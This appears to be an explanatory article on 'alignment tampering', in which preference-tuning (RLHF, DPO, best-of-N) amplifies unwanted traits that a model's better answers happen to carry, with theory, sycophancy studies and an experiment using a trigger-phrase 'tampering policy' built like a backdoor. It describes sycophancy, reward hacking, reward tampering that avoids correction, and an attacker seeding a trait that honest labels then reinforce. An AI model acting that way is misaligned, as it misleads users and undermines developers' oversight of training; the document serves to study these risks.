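# Alignment tampering: how preference-tuning can strengthen biased or misaligned behaviour

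## How preference-tuning works and what alignment tampering is

Preference-tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of its answers are better. To make a chatbot, a developer first trains a model to predict text, then usually trains it to imitate a set of good answers. After that, people or another AI model compare several answers to the same prompt and pick the ones they prefer. Further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions.

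Alignment tampering is one way preference-tuning can go wrong. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) introduced the term for cases in which the model under training influences its own preference data, so that the training strengthens behaviour its developers do not want. This can happen without anyone corrupting the data, if the unwanted behaviour appears more often in the model's good answers than in its bad ones.

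### Collecting the comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the pipeline that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. Later work has mostly used variations of it. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts, and trained a starting model on those answers, which covered about 13,000 prompts. That model then produced four to nine answers to each prompt in a larger set, and a contractor ranked the answers to each prompt from best to worst.

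A ranking of answers to one prompt breaks up into preference pairs, with one answer in each pair marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Four ranked answers give six pairs and nine give 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, so the labels are fairly noisy.

Many developers now use an AI judge for some or all of the comparisons, which is far cheaper. The proportion of human to AI preference data behind the latest models is not public, according to Lambert's short book on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Switching to AI judges changes the kind of error in the data. *ABC-Align* (2026), a paper on correcting such judges, describes their mistakes as systematic rather than random, and collecting more labels does not average out systematic mistakes.

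### Fitting a reward model

People cannot score every answer a model gives during training, so the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to do it for them. The usual recipe rests on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds that a judge will prefer one answer to the other:

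$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and the left-hand side is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 73 per cent, and a three-point lead gives 95 per cent.

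Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights until its scores predict the labels as well as possible, that is, until they make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The reward model's weights are $\theta$, and $r_\theta$ is the score it gives with those weights. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the whole set. If the chosen answer scores three points higher than the rejected one, the pair adds about 0.05 to the sum being averaged. If it scores three points lower, the pair adds about 3.05, and training raises its score relative to the rejected answer's.

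The formula uses only a prompt, two answers and which answer was preferred. When the InstructGPT contractors evaluated answers, they also ticked boxes for made-up facts, harmful advice and nine other things, but the formula cannot use those labels. The strength of a preference also tends to get lost. Lambert notes that some early projects had annotators rate it on an eight-point scale, then kept only which answer was preferred for training.

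### Optimising the policy

In this setting researchers call the language model itself the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. RLHF changes the policy's weights so that its answers score well with the reward model, without letting it wander too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

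The policy under training is $\pi_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting policy. In this formula, $\mathcal{D}$ supplies only the prompts, and the policy generates new answers $y$ to them. The first term is the average score of those answers. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\phi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the formula penalises that difference. Developers usually optimise this objective with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

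The penalty is there because the reward model has only ever seen answers like those of the starting policy, and its scores become unreliable elsewhere. How much $\beta$ matters is easiest to see from the exact solution of the objective, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

If two answers start out equally likely and one scores one point higher, the higher-scoring answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$.

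Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used that same solution to get rid of the separate reward model. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores can be recovered from the policy, and a policy can learn from the preference pairs directly. Their method, DPO, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\phi(x,y_w) - s_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where}\quad s_\phi(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

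$\mathcal{D}$ is still the set of preference pairs, and the other symbols also keep their meanings. The fraction compares how likely an answer is now with how likely it was at the start. The logarithm of that fraction, multiplied by $\beta$, gives $s_\phi$, which replaces the reward model's score. Training makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones, and it has the strongest effect on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The loss is otherwise the same as the reward model's, so DPO uses the same information, which is a prompt, two answers, and which answer was preferred.

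Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without training the policy. The model writes $N$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy case with two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. The user gets the bad output only if all $N$ draws are bad, so the probability of getting the good one is $1 - 1/2^N$. That is 94 per cent for four draws and over 99.99 per cent for sixteen. Further training on the selected answers can carry this effect into the model's weights, and Meta trained Llama 2 on answers selected this way.

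### The two weaknesses

Hahm and colleagues trace alignment tampering to two features of this pipeline. Each label records which answer is better but not why, and the answers being compared come from the same model that will be trained on those comparisons.

Researchers have long worried that preference data doesn't record why an answer was chosen. Lambert points out that "chosen" only means better than the alternatives shown, and every answer in a comparison may be wrong. Any other difference between the chosen and rejected answers could also explain the choice. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) presented the first systematic study of this problem, with test tasks that included a robot helping to feed a person. The rewards learned from preferences relied on features that were only correlated with good behaviour, and on three benchmark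 tasks they failed to produce the behaviour the researchers wanted.

Developers, on the other hand, choose to compare the model's own answers. Models differ in phrasing and layout, so a reward model trained on one model's answers may score another's badly. Lambert reports a working assumption in the field that the best preference data comes from the current model or a close relative, but concedes that there is little public evidence for it. If the assumption is right, giving up the practice would reduce quality, which makes this weakness hard to remove.

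Hahm and colleagues give the example of a model that answers in two styles, each half the time. In one style, the answers are helpful and safe, but they keep mentioning "AI", whether or not the question calls for it. In the other, the answers are poor and do not mention AI. About half of randomly drawn pairs of answers will contain one in each style, and a sensible annotator will choose the helpful one despite its mentions of AI.

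For those mixed pairs, a scoring rule that measured helpfulness would predict every label correctly, but so would one that counted the word "AI", and the loss doesn't favour either rule. Pairs in a single style do provide some information about which rule is right, since their labels depend only on finer differences in quality. The reward model will probably reward both helpfulness and the keyword, and optimisation then increases both. In Hahm and colleagues' experiments, PPO and DPO drove the share of answers containing the keyword to nearly 100 per cent, even though the annotators had done their job properly.

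Each weakness contributes to the problem. If the answers came from many unrelated models, good and bad answers would mention AI about equally often, so the labels would not favour or penalise those mentions much overall. If annotators could record that they chose an answer despite its mentions of AI, the reward model could learn to score quality alone. Even that would not fully solve the problem, because rewarding quality would still select answers that mention AI as long as those are the model's good answers.

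### What counts as alignment tampering

Hahm and colleagues define alignment tampering as a phenomenon in which a language model undergoing alignment influences the preference dataset so that it reflects a preference for undesired behaviour, which RLHF then reinforces. They call the undesired behaviour "bias", a term that covers verbal tics as well as promoting a brand, spreading propaganda or arguing against being switched off. "Influences" is meant in a purely causal sense. The dataset is built from the model's answers, so the model's habits end up in it. The model doesn't need to be aware of the training or intend anything, so "tampering" is a slightly unfortunate word, because it suggests a culprit. Whether a model might deliberately resist retraining is a separate question with its own research literature.

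Alignment tampering is most closely related to reward hacking, the unintended exploitation of a flawed reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor results on the true reward. They also showed that choosing the stand-in carefully offers little protection. If every possible policy is allowed, a better score on the stand-in is guaranteed never to mean a worse true outcome only when one of the two reward functions is constant, and therefore useless. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) made the definition more practical. They require the stand-in to correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and define hacking as optimisation that breaks this correlation and leaves the true reward lower than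 it was at the start.

Hahm and colleagues distinguish the two by saying that reward hacking is a side effect of optimisation, whereas alignment tampering reinforces targeted behaviours. This distinction is not very firm, because the behaviours in their experiments were targets only in that the researchers had picked them, and a model could acquire such a habit by accident. The threshold in Laidlaw and colleagues gives a cleaner test, since it counts training as reward hacking only if the true reward ends up lower than it started. The model that talks about AI does become more helpful with training, so if its developers mind the habit only slightly, the true reward has risen and no reward hacking has occurred. If the habit is political propaganda, the developers will probably judge the model worse than it was before training, and the same process is then both reward hacking and alignment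 tampering.

Reward tampering sounds even closer to alignment tampering. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use the term for an agent that interferes with the process that produces its reward, either by altering the reward function or by distorting the information it receives. Merely gaming a reward function does not count. One type, feedback tampering, is an obvious precursor of alignment tampering because the agent influences how people's feedback trains its reward function. They imagine an agent that is supposed to learn whether its users want rocks or diamonds, but finds that it can collect more reward by rewriting its own reward function and avoiding correction. In such cases, the agent tampers because it can and because doing so raises its reward. Alignment tampering does not require this incentive, since the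 model in the example was mentioning AI in its better answers before any reward model existed.

Finally, in preference poisoning, an outsider inserts or relabels preference pairs to change how the model behaves. Alignment tampering can happen even when the labels are honest. But Hahm and colleagues warn that an attacker could also cause it deliberately by manipulating training data. If the attacker linked a trait to quality before preference-tuning began, honest annotators could then reinforce the trait by choosing the better responses, and a check of the preference labels would find nothing false.

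### Who can influence the data

The model under training is therefore only one of several influences on the preference data. Annotators are the most obvious of the others. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the InstructGPT procedure fits a model to the preferences of the people who label the data and the researchers who instruct them, with some influence from customers. Annotators also have biases that their instructions don't mention, such as preferring answers that are long or that agree with them.

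Data companies often recruit and manage the annotators and deliver their labels in weekly batches. Lambert treats a contract of half a million dollars for this work as small. Teams without that budget tend to use public datasets, AI feedback or somebody else's reward model, and so take on choices that they did not make. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the models that wrote the answers in a public dataset can also pass on a tendency to agree with the user, through data that looks neutral.

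Users write many of the prompts and also rate answers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues accepted at most 200 prompts from any one user account. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals used in training. Both these users and the contractors judged answers that OpenAI's own models wrote, and neither a thumbs-up nor a ranking includes a reason.

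## Theory: when optimisation strengthens an unwanted trait

Preference-tuning strengthens a trait when the trait and a high reward tend to occur together in the starting policy's answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an exact formula for this effect. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when the belief is false, but its main theorem holds for any trait that researchers can measure in a single answer, such as its length or whether it mentions a brand.

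They first take the reward function as given and work out how optimising it affects the trait. Then they ask what kind of labels would produce a reward function that favours the trait. They use β for the strength of optimisation, but in the formulas below β remains the weight on the KL penalty, which is the inverse of theirs, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

### Reweighting the starting policy

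For a single prompt, which the notation below leaves out, the exact solution of the RLHF objective is the starting policy reweighted by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, with a constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the average over the starting policy's answers. To check that no other policy does better, take logarithms and rearrange to get $r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

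$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a similar short proof and some of the formula's history. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists were using it by 2007, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it independently.

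### The covariance theorem

Let $g(y)$ measure how much of the trait an answer has. Its average under the optimal policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$. Subtracting the average under the starting policy gives the theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\; e^{\,r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when they tend to be high together. Since $Z$ is always positive, the sign of the covariance determines whether the trait becomes stronger or weaker. The overall change is the average of the changes on each prompt, so the trait can become stronger overall while becoming weaker on some prompts.

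Every term on the right-hand side describes the starting policy's answers, so a developer can in principle predict the change without training anything. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) includes a calculation of this kind, approximating the optimal policy by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers to each prompt.

The theorem gives the same change for the same covariance, whether the reward model rewards the trait itself or rewards good answers that happen to have it. Alignment tampering therefore doesn't need a biased reward model. Hahm and colleagues found that optimisation increased the rate of the keyword "AI" even when the reward models scored answers containing it lower than otherwise similar answers, because the tampering policy's better answers contained the keyword.

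### Traits that are either present or absent

For a yes/no trait, $g$ is 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and its average is the trait's rate. Let $p$ be the starting rate. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's answers with the trait, and $m_0$ the same average over its answers without the trait. These averages are exponential moments of the reward. The new rate $p'$ then satisfies

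$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

The rate rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when half the answers have the trait and shrinks to zero as the rate approaches zero or one. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model that is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, has almost no sycophancy to amplify.

That is a safe conclusion only when optimisation is fairly weak, because $p$ also appears in the denominator. Written in terms of odds, the formula becomes

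$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{m_1}{m_0}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and a large enough ratio $m_1/m_0$ can make even a rare trait common. Only a trait that never appears in the starting policy's answers to a prompt is certain to stay absent. The same ratio determines the size of the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues propose as a correction.

In the simplest case, answers with the trait have the same distribution of scores as answers without it, but shifted up by Δ points. Then $m_1/m_0 = e^{\Delta/\beta}$. A trait that starts in 20 per cent of answers has odds of 0.25. The odds rise to 0.68 (a rate of about 40 per cent) when Δ/β = 1, and to 5.02 (about 83 per cent) when Δ/β = 3.

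| Δ/β | New rate, starting from 1% | New rate, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 40.5% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 97.4% |
| 10 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

A very slight preference can produce such a change. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of Δ = 0.3 means that judges choose the answer with the trait 57 per cent of the time. Few people would notice that in a set of labels, but with β = 0.1, Δ/β is 3, and the share of answers with the trait rises from 20 to 83 per cent.

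### Weak and strong optimisation

When β is large compared with the rewards, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. The covariance with the exponential then reduces to a covariance with the reward itself, and for a yes/no trait the change is approximately

$$p' - p \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0\big)$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the mean rewards of answers with and without the trait. Under weak optimisation, then, the direction depends only on which group scores higher on average. In the example above, the approximation is accurate at Δ/β = 0.1, where it gives 21.6 per cent. At Δ/β = 3 it gives 68 per cent instead of 83.

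Under strong optimisation, comparing mean scores can wrongly predict whether a trait will become more or less common, because the exponential gives enormous weight to a few very high scores. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a small constructed case, and reversing the roles of its two groups gives a more worrying version. Suppose 20 per cent of answers have an unwanted trait. Every answer without the trait scores 1. Of the answers with it, 99 per cent score 0 and 1 per cent score 10, so their mean is only 0.1. Under weak optimisation (β = 5), the trait's rate falls to about 18 per cent, as the means would suggest. Under stronger optimisation (β = 1), it rises to about 95 per cent, and nearly all of the answers with the trait are ones that scored 10. A developer who had tested the reward model only under weak optimisation would have thought it safe.

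A lemma in the paper explains the reversal. As 1/β increases, the trait's rate changes at a speed equal to the covariance between trait and reward among the current policy's answers. In the example, this covariance starts out negative and becomes positive once the answers scoring 10 make up a noticeable share of the total.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling has a similar theorem. For any answer $y$, let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. For $y$ to win, the other $N-1$ draws must all score no higher, which happens with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$. Since $y$ could be any of the $N$ draws, selection multiplies its starting probability by $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$. Apart from ties, it follows that

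$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

Unlike the theorem for RLHF, this result describes what the method actually does, without assuming that training reaches an optimum. It also depends only on the ranking of the answers. In the example where rare answers score 10, those answers would win just as often if they scored 1.1, and best-of-16 would cut the trait's rate from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. With the same reward model, best-of-16 would therefore make the trait less common, while RLHF with β = 1 would make it more common.

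There is also a limit to how far best-of-N can go. As in the toy case with one good and one bad output, at least one draw must have the trait, so the rate cannot exceed

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Best-of-$N$ sampling can raise a trait's rate no higher than the chance that at least one of the $N$ draws has the trait. The rate reaches this ceiling if every answer with the trait outscores every answer without it. For a trait that starts at 20 per cent, the ceiling is 59 per cent with four draws and 97 per cent with sixteen. A trait that starts at 1 per cent can reach only 15 per cent with sixteen draws, and best-of-$N$ can never multiply a rate by more than $N$. If a measured rate is clearly below the ceiling, some answers without the trait must have outscored answers with it.

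### From the ideal policy to a trained model

The RLHF theorem describes a policy that has fully optimised a fixed reward. Real training stops sooner, and a neural network cannot represent every possible distribution over answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if training can reach only some policies, maximising the RLHF objective means finding the reachable policy with the smallest divergence from the ideal policy, $\pi^*$. This result does not predict how close a particular PPO run will come to $\pi^*$.

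The reward may also change, because some developers collect new comparisons from the tuned policy and retrain the reward model on them. By then both the scores and the answers have changed, so the covariance has to be measured again. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may exploit flaws in its reward model in ways that alter the predicted effect.

A bigger gap is that the formula treats each prompt as a separate problem. In a real network, the same weights produce every answer, so training on one prompt can change the answers to others. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that a dataset full of correct user claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward. The model may then agree with users who are wrong, even if annotators never preferred that. *Sycophantic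 Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports a rise in agreement after training on neutral-looking pairs, which a theory that takes one prompt at a time cannot predict.

### How labels produce a reward gap

If a gap in mean reward decides the direction under weak optimisation, the next thing to explain is where the gap comes from. Shapira and colleagues consider a reward model with unlimited data and no limits on the scores it can assign. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer has the trait and the other does not, directly compare the two groups. For each such pair, take the probability that annotators prefer the answer with the trait and convert it into log-odds. The average over all mixed pairs that the starting policy would generate is the paper's measure of labeller bias:

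$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is a random answer with the trait, $y_0$ is a random answer without it, and $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the share of annotators who would prefer $y_1$. If the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between the two answers' scores, and $B$ equals $\bar r_1 - \bar r_0$. A positive $B$ therefore means that weak optimisation strengthens the trait.

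$B$ can be negative even when answers with the trait win most comparisons. Suppose that nine in ten answers with the trait beat answers without it 60 per cent of the time, while the remaining one in ten are so bad that they win only 1 per cent of the time. Answers with the trait then win 54 per cent of mixed comparisons, but $B$ is about −0.09 because the few near-certain losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

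Real preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry perfectly, so the reward gap can be negative even when $B$ is positive. In one example from the paper, with four possible answers, $B$ is about +0.32 but the gap is about −0.07. Another theorem limits how far a poor fit can lower the gap. If every mixed-pair probability, in both the real preferences and the fitted model, lies between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted probabilities are off by ε on average, then the reward gap is at least $B - \varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02 (two percentage points), the gap must be positive if $B$ is above about 0.22. $B$ reaches that level if annotators choose the answer with the trait about 56 per cent of the time in every mixed pair.

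Shapira and colleagues define $B$ by comparing the answers the policy actually writes, without holding other qualities constant. If the answers with the trait are better overall, $B$ is positive even when annotators are indifferent to the trait or mildly dislike it, which is how alignment tampering works. Their interpretation of a positive $B$ as annotator bias is therefore narrower than their definition. They also argue that, because optimisation only amplifies a bias, its source must lie in the learned reward. In alignment tampering, however, the source is the mixture of answers that the policy produces.

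For sycophancy, there is some evidence that raters really do prefer agreement with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) analysed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Raters may like answers that sound supportive, or they may share the user's mistake and reward the answer that agrees with it. They conjecture, but did not test, that in the second case the bias should be worst when people rate answers to their own questions, as chatbot users do.

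Checking whether annotators agree may not catch such a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about biases caused by raters' working conditions. Raters who share those conditions can all be biased in the same direction, which makes their labels look consistent.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much people favoured agreeable answers in three public datasets of human preferences. An AI grader rated each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries.

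Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. For moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These margins are only a rough guide to $B$, because they are based on how often responses won and not on how decisively. They still suggest that the bias depends a good deal on who does the labelling and what they are asked to judge.

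### Measured reward gaps and changes in behaviour

Shapira and colleagues looked for reward gaps in three public reward models trained on human comparisons: DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), an OpenLLaMA model (3 billion) and Beaver (7 billion). The prompts came from SycophancyEval, which adds pressure from a user to questions from existing tests, mainly the trivia set TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user objected to the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

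For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers from a model instructed to support the user and 64 from the same model instructed to be accurate and to correct the user. They repeated this with a second model to check that the results did not depend on one model's writing. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the supportive answers had a higher mean reward than the corrective ones. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user objected to an earlier answer.

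The reward favoured correction on most prompts but agreement on a large minority. Style may explain some of that minority, because the two instructions probably also changed the tone of the answers, and the researchers did not control for length or for how positive the answers sounded. The equal groups of 64 also differ from what a model would write without instructions, so the experiment did not directly measure the covariance in the theorem.

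Next they tested whether the gap predicted changes in behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a different model, a version of Llama 3 after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). This model wrote its answers without special instructions. As $N$ increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. The result is less surprising because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers, but the sign of the gap still predicted the direction of change in new answers from another model.

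That Llama model was also more sycophantic after tuning with PPO than before. This is weaker support, because the reported increase is for all the prompts together and doesn't show that the gap predicted which prompts would get worse.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide a better test of whether more training increases the effect. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. For each value they trained two copies of a small Llama model, one with a judge that emphasised the value and one with a judge that favoured its opposite. They then measured how often each copy agreed with a user when it should not have. The average difference between paired copies was 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps. It rose to 1.07 after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when the difference had the expected sign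 for all 20 values. They had picked these values to produce an effect, and with 20 random values the differences went in both directions.

Ordinary preference-tuning does not always make models more sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests of sycophancy to compare three open models across their training stages. Preference-tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning. These results are compatible with the theorem, which allows either direction, but they count against any general claim that preference-tuning causes sycophancy.

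Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of open models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. After initial training on text, every model already deferred to claims in the prompt, but the habit of abandoning a correct answer when the user objected was largely absent. That habit appeared in every later version, including those with supervised fine-tuning but no preference-tuning. In those models, preference-tuning started with a habit it could amplify.

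## The main experiment: a model that biases its own preference data

In theory, preference-tuning should make an unwanted trait more common if a model's better answers tend to contain it. To test this, Hahm and colleagues built a model with such a trait, put it through a fairly ordinary preference-tuning pipeline, and measured how often the trait appeared before and after. In the main experiment, the trait was needlessly mentioning "AI". A keyword is easy to count, and annotators have no obvious reason to reward it for its own sake.

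### Building the tampering policy

The starting point was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers trained it on answers that models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family had written to order, using prompts from HH-RLHF. There were three sets of 5,120 examples:

- prompts containing the phrase "can you", with accurate and safe answers that mentioned AI in every sentence after the first
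- other prompts containing "can you", with bad answers that did not mention AI
- prompts without the phrase, also with bad answers that did not mention AI.

The instructions for writing the bad answers called for a reply that orders the user to do something harmful without warning them about the consequences.

One stage of training used the first two sets, which taught the model to answer "can you" prompts in either style. Another stage used the first and third sets, which tied the good style to the phrase. This made "can you" a trigger, a phrase in the prompt that switches on a trained behaviour. Hahm and colleagues borrowed the idea from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker makes a hidden behaviour depend on a phrase that testers are unlikely to try. A later run without a trigger also amplified the bias, so the trigger was not essential.

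This report calls the resulting model the tampering policy. It mentioned AI in 42.4 per cent of its answers to prompts with the trigger and in 11.8 per cent of its answers to other prompts, so the behaviour spread well beyond the prompts meant to trigger it. About 20 per cent of HH-RLHF prompts contain the trigger phrase, "can you", so on an ordinary mix of prompts the two rates would average about 18 per cent, close to the 19.4 per cent that the researchers measured before preference-tuning.

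### From answers to preference pairs

The tampering policy then generated four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them. The ranking instructions listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail and harmlessness, but did not mention the keyword. The top-ranked answer was labelled "chosen" and the bottom-ranked answer "rejected". Four answers form six possible pairs, and the dataset included only this pair, which had the widest difference in quality. If better answers contain the keyword more often, using only this pair also makes the keyword correlate more strongly with the labels.

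Answers that mentioned AI had an average rank of 1.73, against 2.59 for the rest. They came first 53.1 per cent of the time and last only 6.9 per cent of the time. (Ranks one to four average 2.5, so these figures fit together only if about a tenth of the ranked answers mentioned AI. The share in the training data was higher.)

The resulting pairs were very lopsided. The last column gives the results of a survey in which people chose the best and worst of four answers.

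| Best answer | Worst answer | GPT-4.1 labels | Human survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentions AI | does not | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| mentions AI | mentions AI | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| does not | does not | 55.55% | 58.41% |
| does not | mentions AI | 0.12% | 1.31% |

Out of 5,120 pairs, the keyword appeared only in the chosen answer about 2,110 times and only in the rejected answer about six times.

Choosing the best of four answers explains how a habit found in roughly a fifth of the policy's answers appeared in 44 per cent of the chosen ones. If every answer to a prompt with the trigger has a 42.4 per cent chance of mentioning AI, at least one of the four will do so 89 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for a prompt without the trigger. Across the whole mix, 49 per cent of prompts would have at least one such answer, so GPT-4.1 must have ranked one first for nearly all of those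 prompts.

By the same estimate, nearly two thirds of the prompts that produced such an answer did not contain the trigger. Prompts without the trigger are four times as common as prompts with it, and sampling four answers is often enough to get one of a fairly rare kind.

The bias also increased when the researchers took their prompts from other public datasets, which they attribute to "can you" occurring naturally in those datasets too. But in one of them, UltraFeedback, only 4 per cent of prompts contain the phrase, while 30 per cent of pairs had the keyword only in the chosen answer. Most of those pairs must therefore come from prompts without the phrase, and the 11.8 per cent rate on such prompts can account for them.

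### The effect of optimisation

Hahm and colleagues trained a standard reward model on the pairs and used it for PPO and best-of-N sampling. They also trained the tampering policy directly on the pairs with DPO.

| Method | Bias rate before | Bias rate after |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (β = 0.001) | 19.4% | 100% |
| DPO (β = 0.1) | 19.4% | 100% |
| Best-of-16 | 20% | 60% |

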